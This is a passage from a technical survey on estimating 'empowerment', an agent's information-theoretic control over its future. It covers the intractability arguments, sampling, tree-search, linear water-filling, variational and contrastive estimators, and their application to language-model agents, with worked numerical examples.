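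Cognitive scientists had already argued over this kind of escape. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford explain much of human thought by working out the best behaviour for a given goal and environment. They accept that the calculations involved are often intractable, but deny that people have to carry them out. They point out that aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, although birds know nothing about it.

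Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) reply in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that intractability is a property of the relation between inputs and outputs, whatever process produces the outputs. An animal that gave the right output for every input would have solved the problem, consciously or not.

A variation on the formula machine shows that this applies to empowerment. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms. One contains an ordinary switch, which gives one bit of empowerment. The other contains a formula machine that allows a single extra press after success, which gives at least 1.58 bits if the formula has a solution and zero bits otherwise. An agent that always behaved as if it were maximising empowerment would enter the machine's room exactly when the formula had a solution. An onlooker could then solve any satisfiability problem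 by building the machine and watching where the agent went, without knowing anything about the agent's brain.

Van Rooij and colleagues consider several ways to defend "as if" explanations. One is that some physical process other than computation solves the problem. For example, people have claimed that soap bubbles efficiently find the shortest network connecting a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem, but such claims have not held up. Another is that the computation is unconscious or spread across a neural network. This doesn't help, because NP-hardness applies to neural networks as well as to ordinary computers.

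Van Rooij and colleagues object that if "as if" means that people use a heuristic, the theory contradicts itself. A fast heuristic for an intractable problem must give wrong answers for infinitely many inputs. For those inputs, the original theory and the heuristic predict different behaviour, so the accurate theory is the one that describes what the heuristic does. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) makes the same objection and recommends revising the theory. Saying that the brain uses a rough shortcut for empowerment is therefore not yet a theory. A proponent has to specify the quantity that the shortcut computes and show how it relates to control.

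Van Rooij and colleagues use "approximation" more strictly than "heuristic", because it implies a limit on the error. They note that many NP-hard problems remain hard under such a limit, and that anyone who claims a particular one is easier must prove it. The formula machine shows that nobody can prove this about empowerment for all worlds at once unless satisfiability is easy, so a proponent would have to prove it for a narrower set of worlds.

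### Habitats, horizons and small parameters

Van Rooij and colleagues accept one reading of "as if", in which the inputs are limited. A bird can fly in ordinary weather even if no bird could cope with every possible storm. Similarly, an animal might respond correctly to the situations its habitat normally presents and fail elsewhere. In those normal situations, its behaviour would match the theory.

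This is a promising defence of empowerment, because the formula machine is an unusual environment. One wrong press can wipe out everything the agent has done, and the agent can't tell along the way whether it is getting closer. When an animal walks, a slightly different series of steps usually leads to a slightly different place, and many routes lead to the same place. The animal could therefore judge how freely it can move from a small sample of possible routes. The defence is less convincing for tools and alliances, where one missing piece can make all the others useless.

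The defence also has to be made specific. Van Rooij and colleagues ask theorists to specify what counts as normal conditions, and then to prove that the problem is tractable under them. Salge and colleagues concede that their hypothesis may be too generic to test as it stands, and suggest applying it to specific scenarios. Theorists would then have to analyse how hard empowerment is to compute in each one.

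A short horizon is the simplest restriction to analyse. In a known deterministic world, an agent can simulate every action sequence and count the different results. There are 2^L sequences, where L is the number of bits needed to specify one. For the grid agent's 3,125 five-step sequences, L is 11.6. A more detailed world makes each simulation slower but does not add sequences, so if L is small and each simulation is quick, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Noise complicates this, because a single action may then have too many possible results to list.

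L depends on both the number of actions and the horizon. An animal that could tense or relax each of 20 muscles independently would have over a million options at each step. The formula machine needs only one step if the agent can press all its buttons at once. A short horizon therefore helps only if the animal chooses among a few whole movements, such as "climb" or "run left", rather than among all combinations of muscles.

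A short horizon also limits what the hypothesis can explain. The agent that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote simulated with a five-step horizon could not take account of food eight moves away. People save money for things that are years away, and a five-step calculation could explain this only if each step covered a long time. Longer steps keep the number of sequences down, but the brain then has to predict the result of each long step.

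*A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) treats problems of this type as practical even when running time grows exponentially with the parameter, as long as the parameter is sure to stay small. Some evidence suggests that human thinking fits this pattern. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails but its fixed-parameter version holds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks people found difficult were not the hardest ones according to complexity theory.

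A problem that is hard in general also has many easy instances. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* related people's performance on hard problems of the kind they meet in everyday life, such as scheduling and packing, to measurable properties of the particular instance. People cope with some instances and fail at others, so a worst-case proof alone cannot settle whether they have a given capacity.

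### Evolution as the source of the match

An "as if" claim may also be about what natural selection produced. On this reading, selection favoured animals whose fears and appetites led them to places with many options, and no animal had to compute its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggested something like this when they wrote of empowerment condensing into ordinary drives.

Van Rooij and colleagues reply that a capacity is just as hard to exercise however the animal acquired it. The only exception would be a stored answer for every situation, which they think is implausible for capacities that extend to endless new cases. Their reply counts against the claim that evolved drives match empowerment everywhere, but not against the weaker claim that the drives matched it fairly well where the animal's ancestors lived. For example, a rabbit that prefers a burrow with two exits has more ways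 out than one that doesn't, and it doesn't need to calculate how much control it has.

The modest claim still requires selection to have found suitable drives. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three theories on which evolution gave people a mind built to be fast, such as a toolbox of simple rules or a large set of specialised modules. They formalised evolution's task under each theory as finding a mind of the required type whose average score reaches some threshold, given a set of situations and a score for each action in each situation. They proved that this task is NP-hard for all three theories, and that random mutation and selection offer no general way around that hardness.

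A mind that searches through all its options for the best one turned out to be easy to evolve, because one short program covers every situation, but it would be far too slow to use. A collection of separate drives is therefore not necessarily the simpler hypothesis. Drives are easy to run, but we still have to explain how selection found a good set. A general procedure for estimating control might be shorter to specify but harder to run.

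The proof by Rich and colleagues concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that evolution failed to find good drives on Earth. They suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that the tasks organisms face tend to be solvable. But a good rule can exist without adaptation being able to find it. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* gives the example of guessing that the more famous competitor will win. The rule works if fame and winning are correlated, but that correlation doesn't enable adaptation to discover it. Explaining drives by selection therefore depends on a favourable environment just as much as the claim that brains estimate empowerment directly does.

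### How far the inference reaches

Hardness rules out a brain that can compute empowerment, or guarantee a useful approximation of it, in every world that someone could describe. It also rules out behaviour that matches empowerment in all those worlds, whether by calculation, learning or instinct. Both conclusions assume that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, which is widely believed but unproved.

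Computational hardness alone doesn't rule out that brains have a rough sense of control, because the same reasoning would rule out rough planning. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that drawing exact conclusions from probabilities is NP-hard in general and that approximating them is no easier. According to Rich and colleagues, choosing the action with the highest expected benefit is also intractable in general. Yet people judge probabilities and make plans, well enough for many purposes and badly in some cases.

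Empowerment still differs from a simple reward such as the taste of sugar, which an animal can detect without looking ahead. To tell how much control it has, an animal needs some information about what its actions would do. The case against an innate drive for empowerment has to rest on how hard it is to get that information in natural surroundings. The worst-case proofs do not settle that question, which depends on how well fast estimates work in those surroundings and how badly they go wrong outside them.

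## Approximation by sampling and by local linear models

An agent with a model of its world can estimate its empowerment without trying every action sequence. It can try a random sample of sequences in the model and count the different results. Or it can work out how small changes to its actions would alter its expected path, and treat those effects as a linear channel, whose capacity is easy to calculate. Both methods are fast enough to control simulated agents, but they make different kinds of errors.

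### Counting a random sample of outcomes

The simplest method is sparse sampling, which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) introduced for discrete worlds without noise. The agent draws action sequences at random, runs each one in its model, and takes the logarithm of the number of different end states. The model has to be exact. Because there is no noise, finding a state once proves that the agent can reach it.

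If a fraction p(s) of all sequences end in state s, then m random samples include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − (1 − p(s))^m. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of states that the sample finds:

expected states found = Σₛ [1 − (1 − p(s))^m]

The estimate can't be too high, because the agent counts only states it can reach, but it is too low if the sample misses some. Salge and colleagues tested this on artificial cases with ten possible end states. When the ten were equally likely, far fewer than 50 samples gave a good estimate. In another case, 91% of the sequences led to one state and 1% to each of the other nine. By the formula, 100 samples find only 6.7 of the ten states on average.

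The 5×5 grid shows which states a sample misses. With a horizon of eight, an agent in one corner can just reach the opposite corner, but only if it makes four moves along each direction and wastes none. Of its 390,625 sequences, 70 do this, or one in 5,580. An agent on such a small grid would do better to build up lists of reachable cells, which finds all 25 quickly, but the example makes the error easy to calculate:

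| Random sequences tried | Cells found, on average | Estimate (bits) | Chance of finding the opposite corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.1 | 4.2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 23.5 | 4.55 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 24.8 | 4.63 | 83% |
| All 390,625, once each | 25 | 4.64 | 100% |

With 1,000 samples the agent usually misses the opposite corner, but its estimate is less than 0.1 bits too low, since missing one cell in 25 hardly changes the logarithm. The error can be much larger if the missed cell is a doorway, because the sample then also misses the cells behind it.

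Sampling also creates preferences that exact empowerment would not create. At this horizon, every cell on the grid has the same empowerment, 4.64 bits. But 100 samples from the centre reach 24.5 cells on average, compared with 18.1 from a corner, so an agent that relied on the estimate would tend to move towards the centre. Salge and colleagues consider this bias useful. If many sequences lead to a state, the agent can probably still get there when something blocks one of them. With this bias, the agent maximises the quantity in the formula above, which differs slightly from empowerment.

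Salge and colleagues tried the method in their Minecraft-like world, where an agent can pick up and place blocks. For each possible next state, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counted the locations where they ended. In one test, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of the world. Nearly every agent immediately placed a block of earth over the lava and crossed.

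In another test, lava slowly spread across the ground. Some agents built an island, others dug tunnels, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. All of them started in the same position, so only the random sampling could account for the difference. Early on, the estimates for the agent's options were all between 55 and 65 locations, close enough for sampling error to change which option scored highest.

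When outcomes are noisy, counting them overstates control instead. An agent that tried the unreliable switch a few times would soon see both positions and estimate its empowerment at one bit, although it is only 0.53 bits.

### Searching where new states appear

Random sampling works badly when the agent must get through a bottleneck. In their 2018 work on tree search, Salge and colleagues placed an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. To cross, the agent had to start with a specific sequence of four actions. It had 12 actions to choose from at each step, so only one random sequence in 20,736 starts that way.

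Their alternative adapts UCT, a search rule from game-playing programs. It arranges the sequences as a tree, in which each branch is an action and leads to further branches for the actions that could follow. The program records which end states it has found through each branch. When it has tried every branch at a fork, it follows the one with the highest score:

score = end states found / visits + 0.01 √(log(total visits) / visits)

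The first term favours branches that keep leading to different end states, and the second favours branches that the program has rarely explored. When the program's budget runs out, the agent takes the initial action from which the program has found the most end states.

Salge and colleagues also tried three changes to this rule. The first gives a branch extra credit for end states that no neighbouring branch has reached. This helps at a doorway, because sequences that stay in the room mostly lead to the same places. The second counts the states the agent passes through as well as the one it ends in. The third tries all 12 possible last actions whenever the program reaches the last step.

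They compared the methods in 1,000 random worlds, using sequences of four actions. A full search took 22,621 calls to the model, each simulating one action. They then repeatedly halved this budget. With the smallest budgets, random sampling and the plain tree search picked the best first action about a quarter of the time, no better than chance. The versions that tried every possible final action beat chance even with these budgets. With medium budgets, giving extra credit for reaching new end states improved every version. Random sampling caught up somewhat as the budget approached that of a full search, so directing the search helps most when there is little time.

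The bridge test used sequences of ten actions, each chosen from 12, which gives about 62 billion possible sequences. The agents could make at most 10,000 calls to the model, enough for about 1,000 random sequences. Over 100 runs, the random sampler set off towards the bridge 2% of the time, and the tree search with all three changes 52% of the time. If only one of the 12 actions led to the bridge, choosing at random would have given about 8%. The random sampler probably did worse than that because most random sequences starting on the bridge end in the lava, which makes the bridge look like a bad place to be.

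Like random sampling, the tree search needs an exact, noiseless model, and in its plain form it also underestimates empowerment. Early steps can guide the search only if they lead to new end states. With the formula machine from the previous section, nearly every sequence leaves the memory blank, so the search can't tell which presses are right. Counting the states along the way wouldn't help, because the memory passes through many states even if the formula has no solution.

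### Sampling continuous states

Sampling can also replace the integrals that make continuous states so expensive. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, assumed that the results of each action sequence follow a known bell-shaped distribution. They drew random end states from it and used them to estimate the sequence's score in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

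d(a) ≈ average over sampled end states s of log [p(s|a) / q(s)]

Here q(s) is again the probability density of s averaged over all sequences. This technique is called Monte Carlo integration. It avoids dividing the states into bins, but the agent still has to list every action sequence and compare each sampled end state with all of them, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences.

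For a pendulum, Jung and colleagues used five actions, three steps and 200 samples per sequence, which gave 125 sequences and about 3.1 million comparisons for each state. Six steps would have needed 49 billion comparisons. To look further ahead without adding steps, they made the agent hold each action for longer.

The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth. The agent swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced by choosing the action with the highest estimated empowerment. It behaved much like a controller that Jung and colleagues had optimised specifically for this task. The method also balanced a simulated bicycle from many starting positions.

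A third test, in which a two-part gymnast had to swing up into a handstand, is weaker evidence because Jung and colleagues supplied a ready-made balancing action that worked near the handstand. They added it because the gymnast could not balance there using only full force in either direction.

Sampling errors in this method can raise or lower the empowerment estimate, and they sometimes change the outcome. An upright bicycle that had begun to tip at 20 degrees per second recovered when tipping one way but fell when tipping the other. When Jung and colleagues used more samples, it recovered in both cases. Limiting the agent to a few fixed actions can only lower the estimate, because it excludes anything that requires an intermediate force or a quick correction between steps.

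The amount of noise also matters. With too little, all states score close to the maximum, as they do with none. With too much, the results become hard to tell apart. Jung and colleagues had to find a suitable level for each task by trial and error.

In another experiment, an agent learned its model of the pendulum from experience. To predict several steps ahead, it took the most likely result of each step as the starting point for the next. This tends to understate how uncertain the final state is, which would make the agent's control seem greater than it is.

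### A linear channel with a power budget

Monte Carlo integration is slow because the agent compares a long list of separate sequences. A linear model needs no list. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, assumed that over a short time the final state depends on the actions roughly as

S = T A + Z

up to a constant that doesn't affect the capacity. A lists the strengths of the agent's successive actions, and the matrix T holds the effect of each action on each part of the final state. Z is bell-shaped noise, which the researcher can rescale so that its variance is one in every direction. The actions also need a limit on their average squared size, called the power budget P, because an agent with unlimited force would have infinite capacity.

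A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits T into separate channels. Each channel links one combination of actions to one combination of changes in the state, and the channels don't interfere with each other. The singular value σᵢ is the distance the state moves in channel i per unit of action. The empowerment is then

E = max over P₁, P₂, … of Σᵢ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ), where the Pᵢ add up to P

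The 2012 paper prints σᵢ without the square. The square belongs there, because doubling the distance quadruples the power of the signal.

The best way to divide the budget is called water-filling. Each channel gets Pᵢ = μ − 1/σᵢ², or nothing if that is negative, with the level μ set so that the shares add up to P. Channels with larger σᵢ get power first, just as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor fills the deepest part first.

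Suppose a robot can stand on a track or on an open floor. On the track, a push of one unit moves it 3 units forwards or 1 unit sideways. On the floor, the same push moves it 2 units in either direction. With a budget of 4, the shares on the track satisfy (μ − 1/9) + (μ − 1) = 4, so μ is 2.56. The forward channel gets 2.44 and the sideways channel gets 1.56.

| Power budget | Shares on the track | Empowerment on the track | Shares on the floor | Empowerment on the floor |
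|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 1.23 bits | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.00 bits |
| 4 | 2.44 and 1.56 | 2.94 bits | 2 and 2 | 3.17 bits |

A weak robot has more empowerment on the track, where it can put all its power into the direction that works best, while a strong robot has more on the floor.

Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal with a pendulum. Their controller, which used pushes over four time steps, usually swung a weakly powered pendulum up and brought it to rest at the top. When they raised the power to roughly the level at which the pendulum could rise without first swinging back and forth, a second peak in empowerment appeared around the lowest point, and in some cases the pendulum stayed there. Some time step lengths made the pendulum swing without ever settling, but for every power level they tried, at least one length led to the top.

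The matrix shows why the top usually scores higher. For a pendulum at rest, three pushes of length Δt affect its final speed in the proportions 1 + (Δt)²(g/l) cos φ, 1 and 1, where g is gravitational acceleration, l the pendulum's length and φ its angle from the top. If the pendulum is one metre long and each push lasts 0.3 seconds, the first push has 1.88 times the effect of the last when the pendulum starts at the top, where gravity adds to the push, and 0.12 times when it starts at the bottom, where gravity opposes it.

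The linear method is also much faster. Salge and colleagues report that computing empowerment more than two steps ahead for every pendulum state took days with the Monte Carlo methods and less than a second with the linear one. They caution that the methods don't measure exactly the same quantity, but the difference in speed is too large for that to matter much.

An agent without the equations of motion can estimate T from trials. The result was close to the exact calculation with 625 evenly spaced combinations of pushes, but with 625 random ones it was so noisy that the pendulum usually failed to stay up.

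The method's main weakness is that T describes only small changes to one path. Salge and colleagues warn that a collision can make the error arbitrarily large. If a robot is moving freely a short distance from a wall, the linear model may predict that it can keep going, and so overstate its control. The model can also understate control. If the robot's hand is just short of a cup, slightly different actions leave the cup where it is, so the model estimates that the robot has no control over the cup even though it could easily pick it up. The estimate also omits a door a few metres to one side, because small changes to the path don't reach it.

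### Sensitivity to control

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) extended the linear method to long series of small actions. They showed that the empowerment this method gives depends on how sensitive the system is to being pushed, a general relation of which the pendulum result is one instance.

They first predict the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. For each moment on that path, they calculate how a small push would change the next state, and how each later step would stretch or shrink that change. Multiplying these effects gives the push's influence on the final state. A push made ten steps before the last one has 2.6 times the last push's effect if each step enlarges deviations by 10%, and 0.35 times if each step shrinks them by 10%. These influences form the sensitivity matrix, which replaces T in the water-filling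 calculation of empowerment.

Physicists use Lyapunov exponents to measure how quickly small differences in a system grow. Tiomkin and colleagues define "control Lyapunov exponents", which include only the differences that the agent's own actions can produce. They obtain these from the same matrix by considering a single action and a very distant final state. In this approximation, an agent that seeks empowerment goes where small actions have large consequences, such as the upright balance point of a pendulum.

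In the test, the pendulum weighed one kilogram and was one metre long, and the motor could supply at most about a tenth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The horizon was half a second, divided into 500 steps. Even with only five levels of torque, there would be 5^500 possible sequences, a number with 350 digits and far too many to list. With the linear method, the agent got the pendulum upright after about 13 seconds of simulated time. The same method also balanced a pendulum on a moving cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint.

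Whether sensitivity amounts to control depends on where the noise enters. The equations for the single pendulum include random forces on its motion, but the empowerment formula includes only noise in the agent's final observation. Anything that magnifies the agent's pushes therefore makes them easier to detect. An unstable position also magnifies the random forces, so including them would lower the estimate of the agent's control there.

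The method needs equations of motion, or at least a way to measure how the system responds near its current path. It also assumes that the actions and the noise are small. Tiomkin and colleagues think that always moving to the state with the highest empowerment probably won't be enough to control something as complex as a humanoid robot. They suggest combining it with specific goals and a learned model.

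### Other agents as noise

The methods so far assume that only one agent acts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the linear method to several agents by treating the other agents' actions as noise. If a neighbour's pushes raise the noise from 1 to 4, the empowerment of an agent with one channel and a power of 15 falls from 2 bits to 1.12.

The neighbour faces the same problem in reverse, so the best way for each agent to divide its power depends on how the others divide theirs. The program finds the best division for each agent in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no agent can gain by changing. The amount of computation in each round grows with the square of the number of agents.

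In simulations, two pendulums joined by a tendon cooperated if they were about equally strong, and otherwise one came to dominate the other. A flock of 125 agents that would normally all end up heading the same way split into two groups heading in opposite directions when each agent pursued its own empowerment.

Treating others as noise leaves out what an agent could achieve by predicting or directing them. A leader whose followers reliably carry out instructions has a lot of control, but the instructions work through the followers' decisions, which this model treats as noise. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low for an agent with dependable allies. It could be too high for an agent whose rivals watch what it does and undo it, because random noise doesn't respond to the agent's choices.

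## Variational approximation by guessing the action from its result

Variational methods can work without a model that predicts what each action will do, which random sampling and most linear methods need. The agent acts, observes the result, and learns to guess from the result which action it took. If it guesses well, its actions must have had recognisable effects, so the accuracy of its guesses gives a lower bound on its control.

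### A lower bound from a guess

The learned guess is an inverse model, or decoder. It assigns a probability q(a|s, s′) to each action a, given the state s before the action and the state s′ after it. Here a can also be a sequence of actions.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so for a given starting state

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

As noted earlier, the agent chooses the actions itself and so knows H(A). It still has to estimate H(A|S′), which depends on the true probabilities p(a|s, s′):

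H(A|S′) = −E[log p(a|s, s′)]

E stands for the average over actions and results. If the agent uses its own guess q instead of p, it gets

−E[log q(a|s, s′)] = H(A|S′) + E[log (p(a|s, s′) / q(a|s, s′))]

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It measures the decoder's error. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise, so a wrong guess always makes the action look more uncertain than it is. Putting this into the first formula gives

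I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log q(a|s, s′)]

and the gap between the two sides is exactly the decoder's average error. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, took this bound from earlier work by David Barber and Felix Agakov and used it to estimate empowerment. To calculate it, the agent needs only a record of what it did and what followed.

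The noisy switch goes to the position the agent chooses 90% of the time. If the agent chooses "up" and "down" equally often, H(A) is one bit. A perfect decoder assigns a probability of 90% to the action that matches the switch's final position. The average logarithm is then 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or −0.47, and the bound is 0.53 bits, which is the true value. If a decoder assigns that action only 70%, the average is 0.9 log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 log₂ 0.3, or −0.64, and the bound drops to 0.36 bits.

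| Decoder's confidence in the matching action | Lower bound (bits) | Decoder's error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Too much confidence also lowers the bound, because the penalty is large each time the switch fails. A decoder that has the switch backwards, assigning 10% probability to the matching action, gives a bound of −2.0 bits.

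The bound holds on average, but the score from a small sample can exceed it. The switch works ten times in a row about 35% of the time. After such a run, even the perfect decoder's score gives an estimate of 0.85 bits. If the agent fits its decoder to those ten trials, it might conclude that the switch never fails and gives it a full bit of control. A careful estimate therefore needs trials that weren't used to train the decoder.

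### Ignorance that looks like a lack of control

With enough fresh trials, an agent that learns this way will underestimate its control wherever its decoder is poor. Its estimate of 0.36 bits for the 90% switch would be correct for a switch that works 84% of the time. The agent can't tell from the estimate alone whether the switch is unreliable or whether it has not yet learned how the switch behaves.

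An untrained decoder can mislead an agent that seeks empowerment. Suppose one room has the noisy switch, which the agent knows well, and another has a perfect switch that it has never tried. The agent estimates its empowerment at 0.53 bits in the first room. In the second, its untrained decoder gives each action a probability of 50%, so the estimate is zero. The agent stays with the worse switch and never gets the experience that would correct the second estimate, unless something else, such as curiosity, makes it explore.

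The same problem can arise among the actions available in one place. For a fixed decoder, the source distribution that gives the highest bound is

p(a) = 2^u(a) / Z

where u(a) is the average of log₂ q(a|s, s′) over the results of action a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The bound is then log₂ Z. Take an agent with three actions that always lead to three different results, so that its true empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Its decoder recognises two of the results with certainty but gives all three actions equal probability when it sees the third. The weights are 1, 1 and 1/3. The agent should now use the unfamiliar action only one time in seven, and its estimated empowerment is log₂(7/3), or 1.22 bits. It has cut back on the very action that its decoder most needs to see.

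With an exact decoder, alternating between these two updates is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which is guaranteed to converge to the channel capacity. The guarantee doesn't hold when a learned decoder lags behind the source distribution.

### Training the decoder

Mohamed and Rezende trained the decoder and the source distribution together, using neural networks and images of simple simulated worlds. Their program repeats the same cycle many times:

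1. It converts the current image into a short list of numbers that represents the state.
2. It draws a sequence of five actions from the source distribution and carries it out.
3. It adjusts the decoder to give that sequence a higher probability, given the states before and after.
4. It adjusts the source distribution towards sequences that the decoder can recognise.

The decoder guesses the first action in the sequence, then the second given the first, and so on, so it doesn't have to list every possible sequence. Calculating Z would require that list, so the program trains another network to predict log Z from the state alone. Once trained, this network estimates a state's empowerment in one step, without trying any actions there.

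The work in each cycle grows only in proportion to the horizon and the number of actions, whereas the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm must go through a table that grows exponentially with the horizon. But the number of cycles is not guaranteed to stay small. On the formula machine, for example, the decoder would have almost no successes to learn from.

Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates in worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also compute the exact values. In a large room, a cross-shaped room and a pair of connected rooms, the estimates and the exact values were highest in the same places. For the pair of rooms, they report a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90, which is impossible for a straight-line fit because R² is the square of the correlation. The 1.00 is probably the slope of the line in their plot, and the true correlation was probably about 0.95. The line also lies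 0.12 bits below the exact values, most of which were between 2 and 4 bits. The estimates are therefore accurate enough to choose where to go in a small world.

They also tried the method where exact calculation was impractical. In one world, empowerment was highest near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. In another, the agent built a wall to keep lava out of its corridor. In a third, a simulated ball learned to roll away from a predator. The behaviour is sensible in each case, but these tests can't show how close the estimates were to the true values.

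### Choosing among actions and skills

Training the source distribution is difficult, so many later methods use a uniform one instead. How much worse this makes the result depends on what the agent is choosing among.

Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to the same result, and the other leads to a different one. If the agent chooses uniformly, the common result occurs 99% of the time, and the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Under the best source distribution, the agent chooses the other action half the time, which gives one bit. An estimate based on uniform choice would therefore miss more than nine-tenths of the agent's control, even with a perfect decoder.

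In 2016, Karol Gregor, Danilo Jimenez Rezende and Daan Wierstra proposed variational intrinsic control, a method that replaces action sequences with skills. A skill is a way of behaving, labelled by a code z. The agent picks a code at the start and follows a policy that depends on the code and on what it observes along the way, so its control is closed-loop. The decoder guesses the code from where the agent ends up. The agent receives a reward for ending in states that make its code easy to guess, so different skills gradually come to end in different states.

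A uniform source distribution does much less harm with skills, because the agent can learn which behaviour to assign to each skill. If the agent with 100 actions has two skills, it can learn to use one for the odd action and the other for any of the rest. Choosing uniformly between them then gives the full bit.

A small loss can remain when the number of skills is limited. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives an example with the same numbers as the door with the stiff latch. Two equally likely skills fall about 0.01 bits short of the capacity, because the agent should pull only 40% of the time. With five equally likely skills, two could mean "pull" and three "wait", which gives exactly the right proportions. The paper also proves that nothing is lost if the code is drawn uniformly from a continuous range, since the policy can assign any share of the range to each behaviour.

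In theory, Gregor and colleagues allowed the source distribution to be learned, but in practice they used a uniform distribution over a fixed set of skills. *Diversity Is All You Need* (Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) also fixed the distribution as uniform.

A 2020 method by Archit Sharma and colleagues instead predicts the result from the skill. This requires an estimate of how likely each result is overall. Errors in the prediction lower the computed value, but errors in that estimate raise it, so the value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

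### Instability, bias and the need for data

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, criticise variational methods for needing a lot of experience, often being unstable in training, and possibly giving biased estimates. The bias arises because the variational bound is lower than the true empowerment by the decoder's error, which can differ from state to state. A state that the agent rarely visits may therefore get a lower estimate than a familiar one where the agent has less control.

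Training is likely to be unstable when an agent uses a variational bound to seek empowerment, because it has to learn three things at once: the decoder, the source distribution and the policy that determines where the agent goes. A change in the source distribution alters the decoder's training data, and a change in the decoder alters the policy's reward. The policy then takes the agent to new states, where the decoder may be wrong again.

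Zhao and colleagues' alternative, Latent-GCE, uses a linear channel again. Some networks compress states and action sequences into lists of numbers so that the final state depends roughly linearly on the actions. Another network predicts the matrix of that linear relationship from the starting state. Water-filling then computes the empowerment from this matrix, so the method needs neither a decoder that guesses actions nor a learned source distribution.

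The researchers compared Latent-GCE with variational methods on several simple systems. For a ball moving in a box, all the methods found that empowerment is highest in the middle. A pendulum was harder, and only Latent-GCE consistently learned to balance it upright, though a 2019 variational method by Maximilian Karl and colleagues also produced a map of empowerment similar to the reference map. Over ten runs with different random starts, Latent-GCE's estimates settled faster and varied less. Latent-GCE also worked from images of the pendulum, while Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to assign high empowerment to the upright position from images.

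The comparison is good evidence of instability, but it is biased towards Latent-GCE on accuracy, because the reference map for the pendulum came from the linear formula for three time steps, which shares Latent-GCE's main assumption. Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but this can be true only if the compressed system really is a linear channel with bell-shaped noise. If it isn't, the estimate can be too high or too low, whereas the variational bound errs in a known direction on average. In their most complex test, a one-legged hopping robot learned to stay standing, but it was compared only with a robot that moved at random.

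### Contrastive estimators and language-model agents

A decoder has to give a probability to every possible action or skill. Contrastive estimators replace this with the easier task of picking the real result of an action from a set that also includes results from unrelated trials. A network scores each candidate, and training raises the score of the real result relative to the rest.

The standard version, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on mutual information that can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. With eight candidates, the bound is at most 3 bits, even if the agent can reliably produce 16 different results and so has 4 bits of empowerment. Using more candidates raises the limit but takes more computation.

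*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies this approach to language-model agents, which are programs that read text describing a situation and write their next action. Text makes counting unreliable, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. The paper's method, EELMA, first converts each description into a list of numbers that should be similar for descriptions with the same meaning.

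EELMA then trains two scores for how well a later observation fits the present one, only one of which takes the agent's action into account. The average difference between the scores indicates how much knowing the action helps predict the future. This difference isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can be biased when the line-up is limited in size or training is imperfect.

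Song and colleagues tested EELMA in text versions of a 5×5 grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Both are small enough to calculate the true empowerment values directly. Using 800 runs by GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found that EELMA's estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 with the true values. EELMA was therefore good at telling which states gave more control, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the states, so these figures don't show how accurate the amounts were. When they reworded the descriptions, direct counting became much less accurate, while EELMA's estimates changed little.

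EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does. The agents pursued different goals in different runs, which made them take different actions from the same state. An agent that had the same goal every time and always took the same best action would score zero, however capable it was. Song and colleagues found that the score correlated strongly with average task performance, which supports its use as a rough measure of ability when the goals are varied.

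### Exerting control and being in a position to exert it

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Catherine Ji, Vivek Myers, Sergey Levine and Benjamin Eysenbach) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent trained for effective empowerment learns a separate route down for each skill, while one trained for potential empowerment climbs to the top, where all those routes are available.

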